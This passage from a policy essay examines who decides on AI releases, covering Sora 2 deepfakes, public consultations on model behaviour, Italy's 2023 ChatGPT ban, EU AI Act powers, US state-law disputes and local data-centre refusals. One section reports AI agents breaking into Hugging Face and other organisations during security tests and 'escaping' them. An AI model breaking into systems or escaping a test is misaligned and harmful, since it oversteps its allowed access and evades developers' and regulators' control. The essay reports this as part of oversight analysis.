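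The public, which has to live with convincing fakes, had no procedure at all. People who never installed Sora could still see its videos on Instagram or receive them from a relative. The watermark was these viewers' main protection, and within a week people were posting instructions for removing it. In November 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2, accusing it of "reckless disregard" for product safety and democracy, among other things (Common Dreams' *Watchdog Warns of Increased AI Propaganda, Deepfakes, and Harassment* (2025)). OpenAI, which had just extended the app to Android phones and several Asian countries, kept the service running. No American authority had to approve the release, and viewers, unlike film studios, had no obvious claim to bring to court.

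### Lasting harm, or only an early start?

Sam Gregory runs Witness, a non-profit that works against deceptive AI. He told Field that he did not regret the loss of a tool for making "AI slop", but was angry about what OpenAI had "normalized" in six months. He said people were now unsure about what they saw online, whether it was a joke or footage of fighting in Iran, and that the consequences would "reverberate even if the app is gone". He also complained that companies seem to change course for business reasons, not because of harm.

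OpenAI's defenders can reply that people would have lost this certainty anyway. Veo 3 was already available, and competitors kept improving their models after Sora closed. *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, a commentary written at the launch, argued that OpenAI was, if anything, too cautious about real people's faces, and expected some rivals to be far less scrupulous. Nobody has measured how much of the current doubt about video comes from Sora, so Gregory cannot show that the world would be much different without it.

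But the reply justifies only part of what OpenAI did. The prospect of someone soon making convincing fakes is a good reason to warn people, publish examples and develop labels that are hard to remove. It does not explain why the warning had to include an endless feed of fakes, or a version for developers within a week. OpenAI could also have chosen not to run such an app, as it showed in March 2026 by closing Sora to use the computing power for something else.

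## Public consultations run by AI companies

In May 2023, more than two years before it released Sora 2, OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems" and that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". It admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

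Bounds set what a system may do, and defaults set how it behaves until a user changes its settings. Deployment decisions determine whether and when people get the system, so a company could let the public settle every default and still decide alone what to release.

### OpenAI's grants for democratic experiments

Three days after making these promises, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people and decide how to choose them. OpenAI suggested questions such as when a chatbot may give medical advice, whether it should offer emotional support, and whom an image generator should draw when a user asks for "a CEO". Teams could also write their own questions, but OpenAI limited the grants to model behaviour so that it could test a modified model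 against the original.

OpenAI also encouraged questions that people could not answer with a simple yes or no. Such questions make sense for testing methods of deliberation, but whether to release a model is a yes-or-no question. OpenAI said that the results were not binding, "at least for now", and that the answers mattered less than better methods of reaching them.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications, and a committee of its staff and outside experts picked the ten teams. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes the different ways they combined people's answers. One team gave participants voting tokens to spread over several statements, so they could show how strongly they felt. Another, called Collective Dialogues, looked for policies that opposing groups would all support. Each guideline its American participants produced, including one on vaccine information,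 had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. This is encouraging evidence that people with different political views can agree on how a chatbot should handle political topics.

Other results make it harder to treat the answers as the public's settled view. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and many found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Many also found that participants left more hopeful that the public could help guide AI. They had some reason to be, having just watched strangers work through a hard question together. But the sessions gave them no power over any model, so they could become more confident in public control without the public gaining any more of it.

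After the grants, OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public views on model behaviour and using them in training.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, called a "constitution". An AI model compares two replies to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes Claude more likely to give replies like it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, points out that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the unexplained choices of paid raters.

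In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked 1,002 American adults to write a list of principles for an AI model to follow (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They recruited participants to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but accepted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because pilots without this filter had produced confused answers. The sample therefore left out people who had paid AI little attention, although AI may affect them just as much.

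Participants voted on one another's statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense and anything out of scope. One rejected statement was that people with a criminal record should not have access to AI, according to Anthropic's own account, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*. This was an opinion about who should have access to the chatbot, which the exercise did not cover.

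The researchers then sorted participants into two groups, A and B, by how they had voted. They scored each statement *s* by multiplying the estimated chances that a random member of each group would agree with it:

score(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other supported would score 0.72 and fail, because the cut-off was 0.723. The researchers had chosen that cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is only partly right to call the process a kind of majority rule, because the larger group could not pass a statement that the smaller one rejected. A minority spread across both groups could still be outvoted.

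The scoring works well for deciding a chatbot's manners. "Choose the response that is most friendly" passed fairly easily, while a statement putting the common good first and one putting individual liberty first both failed. The method would work badly for deciding whether to build a more powerful model, because people disagree about that. It would discard both answers and leave the developer's existing plan in place.

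Anthropic trained two small research models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the company and the other based on public input. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on it did about as well as the other in language and mathematics and showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. Public input therefore changed the model's behaviour with no obvious loss of ability, although Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution.

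The instructions had promised participants that the rules would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", that the chatbot would be "widely used", and that voters would play a part in decisions at a leading AI laboratory. Instead, the public's full list went into a research model. In March 2024 Anthropic said that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The project therefore affected a real product, but Anthropic chose which principle to use.

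Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not cover public input into governance decisions and could do harm by distracting from it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which Fortune (2026) describes as open to revision as the company's thinking develops. Anthropic treats it as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave and says that publishing it lets people give useful feedback. Such feedback can improve the text, but it gives readers less influence than a vote on its contents would.

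### OpenAI's survey on its rules for models

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In August 2025, OpenAI published a fuller exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), with about 1,000 participants from 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to be able to read English.

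OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts that it had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. The participants, who did not read the Model Spec, ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their ranking. One sample prompt in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* was a request for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini.

OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. OpenAI admits that some of that agreement may have come from the model's earlier training on human preferences. The figure therefore does not show that 80% of the document has public support. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

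Researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes, partly by hand and partly with another AI model, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular audiences, although participants supported both.

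OpenAI's caution is easy to defend. Its reviewers considered the risk of mass manipulation, whereas a participant who sees one persuasive leaflet has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a different leaflet to every voter. But participants missed this risk partly because the survey had them judge each case in isolation. OpenAI could have explained the risk and asked them again.

The survey also left out the decision that ChatGPT's users cared about most that month, the removal of GPT-4o.

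### From behaviour to release

| Decision | OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | OpenAI's survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a model behaves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its default settings | Yes | Only through the rules on behaviour | Yes |
| Whether to release it | Not on OpenAI's list | No | No |
| When to release it | Not on OpenAI's list | No | No |
| Whether to build the next one | Not on OpenAI's list | No | No |

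A grant team may have asked its own question about one of the last three decisions, but OpenAI had not offered to act on the answer. In all three exercises, the company also kept the final decision on the matters it did ask about. This is reasonable for a first experiment, since nobody should bind a product used by millions to an untested voting method, but it is harder to justify as a permanent arrangement. OpenAI now describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", which is a large claim for a survey whose results the company's own reviewers can overrule.

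### Why wide access is not a say

Companies often say they are democratising AI when they mean more people can use it. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish this from democratising its governance, which means sharing influence over decisions about who may use, develop and release AI. They also discuss sharing the development work and the profits.

Wider use and shared governance can conflict, because a public with real influence might decide to restrict access. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it, and someone could use it to design poisons. A public that controlled the system might let only a few licensed laboratories run it and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. That decision would be more democratic than a developer's decision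 to offer the system to anyone with an account, even though fewer people could use it.

In these terms, ChatGPT's users have access to AI but no share in governing it. Altman's recent remarks blur this distinction. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", and that he feared a few companies or people would end up controlling AI (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026)). He also warned against giving up a lot of liberty for safety. But his example of how AI gives people more autonomy was a coming boom in small businesses. People who use AI to start a business gain some control over their own future, but no say in what OpenAI releases.

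### Could the public judge a release?

There is a serious argument for consulting people only about a model's behaviour. Anyone can read two replies and say which is better, whereas a decision about release may depend on specialist tests and on security weaknesses that the company cannot safely describe in public. For example, explaining how a model could break into a bank would help criminals. The confused answers in Anthropic's pilots also suggest that people who know little about AI find even simple questions about it difficult.

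However, secrecy affects some questions about release much more than others. People don't need confidential information to say how long a company should wait between models, what evidence of safety it should publish first, or whether they want systems that can replace most office workers. For questions that do depend on confidential information, a company could show it to a small outside panel bound to keep it confidential. The need for secrecy is a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but it does not follow that the developer should decide.

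In other fields, the law sometimes requires consent before a project begins. Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, cite India's 2013 land acquisition law, which requires 80% of affected families to agree before the state takes land for a private company's project with a public purpose. Nobody could apply that rule directly to a frontier model, which affects too many people to ask each one.

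Seger and colleagues suggest a citizens' assembly for such cases. The organisers draw a representative group by lot, give its members time and access to experts, and ask them for a decision. A company can choose to hand a decision to such a group. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run near-global deliberations on difficult questions about its own products, so size alone is not an obstacle. Governments have also tried the method on AI. In 2024 Belgium brought together sixty randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. They advised on how to use and govern it, but no company's release depended on their advice.

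Nuclear power provides the best test of whether ordinary people can handle a decision to build. In 2017 South Korea's government suspended work on two partly built reactors and asked 471 citizens whether to finish them. The citizens studied the arguments for about a month and then met for three days. Although nuclear plants involve difficult engineering and security secrets, the panel reached a clear answer, with about 60% voting to finish the reactors. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on scrapping them, but his government accepted the result and construction resumed.

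The Korean panel suggests that developers need not assume an informed public would refuse everything. But it had two advantages that a panel on a frontier model would lack. Its members were judging a familiar kind of power station, while a model's developers may not know what it can do until they have trained it. The government could also stop work on both reactors while the panel met, whereas an AI company can pause only its own model.

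## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT and the legal power to stop a model

A government can stop a model it did not build if the law gives it grounds. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, the president of Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Italy became the first Western country to block ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the chatbot there for about four weeks.

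### Four weeks without ChatGPT

The president used an urgency procedure that let him act alone, and the authority's board approved the order nine days later. He relied on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which allows a national authority to limit or ban the processing of personal data. Because a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, the order in practice forced OpenAI to leave Italy, though it did not forbid chatbots as such. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company blocked Italian users and said it was willing to cooperate.

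Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed data about users' conversations and subscribers' payments. The authority's announcement, which VareseNews (2023) printed, also accused OpenAI of collecting people's data without telling them and without a legal basis. The authority objected, too, that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and that nothing kept children from using it. All of these complaints concern personal data. The authority had no power to decide whether chatbots were good for Italian schools, or whether OpenAI should build a stronger model.

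OpenAI's managers met the authority's board by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The authority promised to suspend its order if OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used people's data for training. It also had to give people a way to object to this use, and a way to have false statements about themselves corrected or erased. Users in Italy had to state their age before they could return. The last two conditions required a public information campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers by 15 May, and a plan for proper age checks by 31 May.

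ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April. Under the order, anyone whose data OpenAI had used for training gained the right to object, including people who had never used ChatGPT. Avoiding the product had not given them this protection. OpenAI extended the right to people across Europe.

The conditions were mild. The authority let OpenAI choose between asking for consent and claiming a "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use people's data unless they object. The age check relied on the age users typed in. No condition dealt with what the model could do or when OpenAI could release its successor. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the order, and Italian subscribers regained access to it along with the rest of the service.

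### What programmers did during the ban

A veto is easier to use if stopping the product does little damage. Within weeks of the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), two economists at Monash University in Australia, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban.

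That figure refers to the chance that a programmer published a finished version of a piece of software on a given day, which was normally about 2.4% and fell by 1.2 percentage points. The drop occurred only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change, and the researchers found no effect over the next three working days.

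Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. It added Spain to the comparison and followed more than 36,000 programmers over four working days before the ban and four after it. It found no significant change in overall output, although Italian programmers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, and other people accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners code with errors they could not recognise, or it may have been distracting them.

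*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates instead that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week of the ban. The studies use different measures, and a few days of data just before Easter are too little to choose between them. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout the ban. But even an 8.7% fall is modest, so there is little evidence that Italian programmers depended on ChatGPT by April 2023. The same halt would probably be much more disruptive now that firms have spent three more years building their work around such tools, as the Collingridge dilemma would predict.

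Some people also got around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can bypass a national block by making a user's connection appear to come from another country. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on an index that runs from 0 to 100, and the average rise over the week was about 21 points. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by a little under 10%. Neither figure measures how many people reached ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky also point out that many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so a block can be effective in offices even if people bypass it at home.

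The order worked despite these leaks because it put pressure on the company, which wanted to operate legally in Italy and changed its service in order to return. A block would be much weaker against a developer with no interest in the Italian market, and weaker still against a model that people had already downloaded.

### The fine and the court in Rome

The authority's investigation continued for a year and a half after ChatGPT returned. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and published that December, it fined OpenAI €15 million. This was the first GDPR fine for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The authority found that OpenAI had trained its models without a proper legal basis, failed to inform people properly, failed to check users' ages and failed to notify the authority of the data leak. It also penalised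 OpenAI for not running the information campaign ordered in 2023, and ordered a new six-month campaign (ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*).

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, after considering only the first ground. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court ruled that Italy had no right to judge the company, but did not clear OpenAI of the violations. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time of the ban, but had since established itself in Ireland. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases.

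The judgment also cancelled the campaign, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), an announcement by Wilson Sonsini, a law firm whose clients include OpenAI. This was arguably the bigger loss, because the campaign was the only measure meant to inform all Italians, including those who would never read a privacy notice. The authority had first demanded it three years earlier.

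The ruling did not concern the emergency order of 2023. The authority used the same power in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot whose developers had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. A national authority can now usually act alone against a company with a base in another EU country only in urgent cases and for up to three months, which is still longer than ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy.

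### What the EU can do since August 2026

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR because it covers the model itself and not only the data. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of the most powerful models, those that pose "systemic risk", to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

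These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office now has powers ranging from requesting information to removing a model from the market.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | When it can do so | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check whether a developer meets its duties | Several rounds of requests since August |
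| 92 | Evaluate the model itself | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | None |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where "necessary and appropriate"; an order to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that raised serious concern | None |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After a deliberate or negligent breach, or a refusal to cooperate | None |

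Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate a model even before its release. The developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, but it may then release the model without asking for approval or waiting for an evaluation, unless the Commission intervenes.

The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked leading developers about safety, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

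In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a security test its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then admitted that its models had broken into three organisations. On 11 September, a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the AI Office asked both companies about the break-ins.

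Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. A Commission official argued that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Article 55 partly supports this reading because it requires developers to reduce risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its use. A court may have to settle this. If the companies win, the Commission will be able to keep a dangerous model from customers but not to act on what the model does before its developer releases it.

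The Commission also depends on developers for information. In November its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The AI Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, and their answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

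In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, it had still only asked for information. The Italian authority had suspended ChatGPT ten days after a data leak, but the Commission was still assessing the answers it had received about five months after the Hugging Face break-in. Some of this delay is reasonable, since a recall would affect a whole continent and the Commission would have to defend it in court. A recall would also be politically difficult, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

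Virkkunen has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The EU has no such rule for general-purpose models, but it does ban certain uses of AI outright. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale and use of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). The ban took effect about eleven months after the scandal over such images made with Grok. Legislators can evidently act within a year when the harm is visible and the product has few defenders, but a frontier model has hundreds of millions of users, and most of what they do with it is harmless.

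### American rules and the dispute over who may write them

No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. California has the most established state law, in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. Illinois has added independent audits. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with the governor dropped this rule.

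Such laws make it easier for outsiders to judge a release, and a developer that has to publish its safety plan may follow it more carefully. But the laws don't give anyone outside the company the power to block a release. California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which a leading developer could treat as a minor expense.

The US federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

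China's formal rules are stricter. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register a chatbot before offering it to the public, which in practice works as a licence. But the assessment also covers political content, and officials conduct it without consulting the public. Requiring permission before release can therefore take the decision away from the developer without giving it to the people affected.

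In the United States, much of the argument since 2025 has been about whether states may regulate AI. The technology industry and the White House want federal law to override state rules, an approach called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose rules the administration considered "onerous" (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

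An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but federal pressure can still stop one. In February 2026, a Utah bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In May, Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

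Congress has not yet decided whether to override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding them for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the state laws' content. On 19 November, Trahan announced that she would change the bill so that stricter state laws remain in force.

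The industry's complaint is reasonable because fifty state definitions of a frontier model would cost small companies more than large ones. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a strong objection to a freeze that doesn't replace state rules with an adequate federal one. A three-year ban on responding defeats the purpose of gradual release if that purpose is to let institutions respond to each new model.

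Voters have had some say through ordinary elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and that an NBC exit poll found AI and data centres had weighed heavily on the choices of more than half of voters. However, the poll question combined the two issues, and voters could have been swayed in either direction. The new Congress does not meet until January, so the result had not changed any federal rule by early December.

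### Forty-four months and 17 leading models

The EU could first enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. The leading model had therefore changed many times after legislators wrote the rules and before the Commission could enforce them.

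The leading AI system changes every seven weeks, which is evidence against the hope that policymakers will have dealt with one system before the next arrives. No parliament could debate each new system that quickly, let alone hold a trial and a vote as Stockholm did.

The number of times the leading model changed is a poor measure of how much AI improved, because a model can take the lead by a small margin and lose it a month later. A new leading model doesn't make the law obsolete either, since the AI Act regulates general-purpose models as a class. Legislators also caused part of the delay. Gradual release gave the EU time to write the Act, which came into force in August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's launch. But legislators gave developers another 24 months to prepare before the Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. At Epoch AI's average pace, the leading model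 changed about 15 times during those 24 months.

The comparison cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had kept its models private. European legislators might then have had less reason to regulate general-purpose models strictly. American legislators saw the same products over the same period and passed no comprehensive federal law, so time and exposure are not enough to produce one.

Italy acted much faster because it did not need a new law. The GDPR had applied since 2018 and does not mention chatbots, but it gave the authority a general power to suspend any service that misused personal data. To stop a dangerous model in the same way, a similar power would have to exist before the model did, and someone outside the company would have to be willing to use that power before people depended on the product.

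## Local decisions to refuse AI data centres, 2025–2026

American AI companies can release a frontier model without permission, but they usually need permission to build the data centres where they train and run it. These very large buildings full of computers need land, electricity and often water for cooling. Residents and officials can therefore refuse a data centre before it is built, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could refuse ChatGPT or Sora 2 before their release.

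### Five points of refusal

Local governments can refuse data centres through *zoning*, the local rules on what an owner may build on each piece of land. Developers often want farmland, so they have to ask a council or county board to rezone it, usually after a public hearing. Officials can vote no, or change the rules for everyone. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study for the consultancy Carbon Direct, describes a case in Peculiar, Missouri. The town's board voted 6–0 in April 2024 to approve rezoning for a $1.5 billion project. Six months later, after an outcry over secret agreements, the same board unanimously removed data centres from the town's zoning code.

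A state's *utility commission* regulates its electricity companies. It decides what customers pay and, in many states, whether a company may build new power plants and lines. State agencies seldom refuse a data centre outright, and theirs was the rarest kind of refusal among the 46 projects that Gutierrez studied. Regulators can instead make the data centre pay for the power lines it needs, as Virginia now does.

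A large data centre that relies on the public electricity supply also needs a grid connection. A utility or grid operator can delay that connection for years if there is not enough power.

Tax incentives give local officials a weaker way to refuse. Counties often offer lower taxes to attract a project, and withdrawing the offer may make the project less profitable without forbidding it. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* cites King George County, Virginia, which approved a $6 billion Amazon project with a tax reduction in December 2023. A newly elected board voted to renegotiate a few months later, and the dispute was still unresolved in March 2025.

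Finally, residents can vote on data centres directly or vote out the officials who approved one. In Warrenton, Virginia, the town council voted 4–3 in 2023 to approve an Amazon data centre. All four supporters lost their seats in November 2024, and the new council reversed the decision.

### Three projects that residents stopped

In 2025 Google planned a data centre worth about $1 billion in Franklin Township, Indianapolis. It used a shell company to keep its name out of the proposal for nearly six months. On 1 July a local broadcaster identified Google after a resident requested public records. Opponents from both political parties packed the meetings that followed, and in September Google withdrew the proposal minutes before the council was due to vote. The timing was tactical, because Google could apply again after three months but would have had to wait a year after a refusal.

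In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the developer Balico proposed an $8.85 billion data centre campus with its own gas power station. On 15 April 2025, the county board voted 5–2 against letting Balico withdraw its application, then 6–1 against the rezoning. Three days before the votes, an environmental law group that opposed the project had published a Harvard study that put the power station's cumulative healthcare costs at $625 million, and residents repeatedly cited it.

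The largest of the three was a 2,100-acre project near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia, which Data Center Watch valued at $24.7 billion. The county had approved the rezoning, and a judge dismissed one challenge in 2024, but opponents appealed. In July 2026 QTS, one of the two developers, abandoned the project after protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global (2026).

### State pauses and the November 2026 ballots

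On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to one year. By then, lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay new ones. Six of these bills had failed, and a governor had vetoed another.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data-centre connections to the power grid during an energy audit, according to *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article by Slade, Stockton and colleagues in an advocacy outlet. Such a pause is temporary and does not affect data centres that are already connected. It also does not in itself stop a company from building a data centre with its own power station. A survey report from the Annenberg Public Policy Center instead describes the measure as a pause in issuing permits for large data centres, which could also cover those with their own power stations. Under either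 description, the measure restricted buildings and their power supply, and AI companies remained free to train and release models elsewhere.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of the votes, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% voted for restrictions. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for certain industrial projects, including data centres (Chen 2026, in *Election results 2026*).

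Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) exaggerates in stating that voters everywhere else banned data centres or halted all planned ones. Some measures only required public hearings, others lasted 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six places that voted for outright bans. A Kansas measure forbids data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The ban lasts ten years unless voters reverse it.

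The most common limit was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. This comes close to a ban on large AI data centres, since Gutierrez used 100 megawatts as the usual threshold for calling a project AI-driven.

Across all the measures, 77% of votes were for restrictions. But Slade and colleagues counted only about 266,000 votes, and citizens had started more than half of the measures, so opposition in these places was already strong. The result is better evidence that residents can use this power than of what the whole country wants.

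### How many projects have people stopped?

The most widely used national count comes from Data Center Watch, a research group run by the AI security firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that quarter. For the second quarter, the group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

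The group searches local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. It calls a project "blocked" if officials refuse it or the developer withdraws because of opposition, and "delayed" if the timetable slips while the developer is still seeking approval. Only $18 billion of the $64 billion total in the group's first report, published in 2025, was blocked.

The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) objected that several of the large projects listed as blocked in the Data Center Watch report had faced no opposition from local groups. This seems mistaken, since the report describes local objections to all six. But Data Center Watch warns that power supply, regulation and market conditions also cause delays, so its totals do not measure the effect of opposition alone.

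Gutierrez used a narrower definition, counting only projects stopped by opposition, and found 46 between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. Officials formally refused seven of them. Developers withdrew 20 before a vote, so the threat of a vote stopped more projects than formal refusals did.

### Water and bills, or AI itself?

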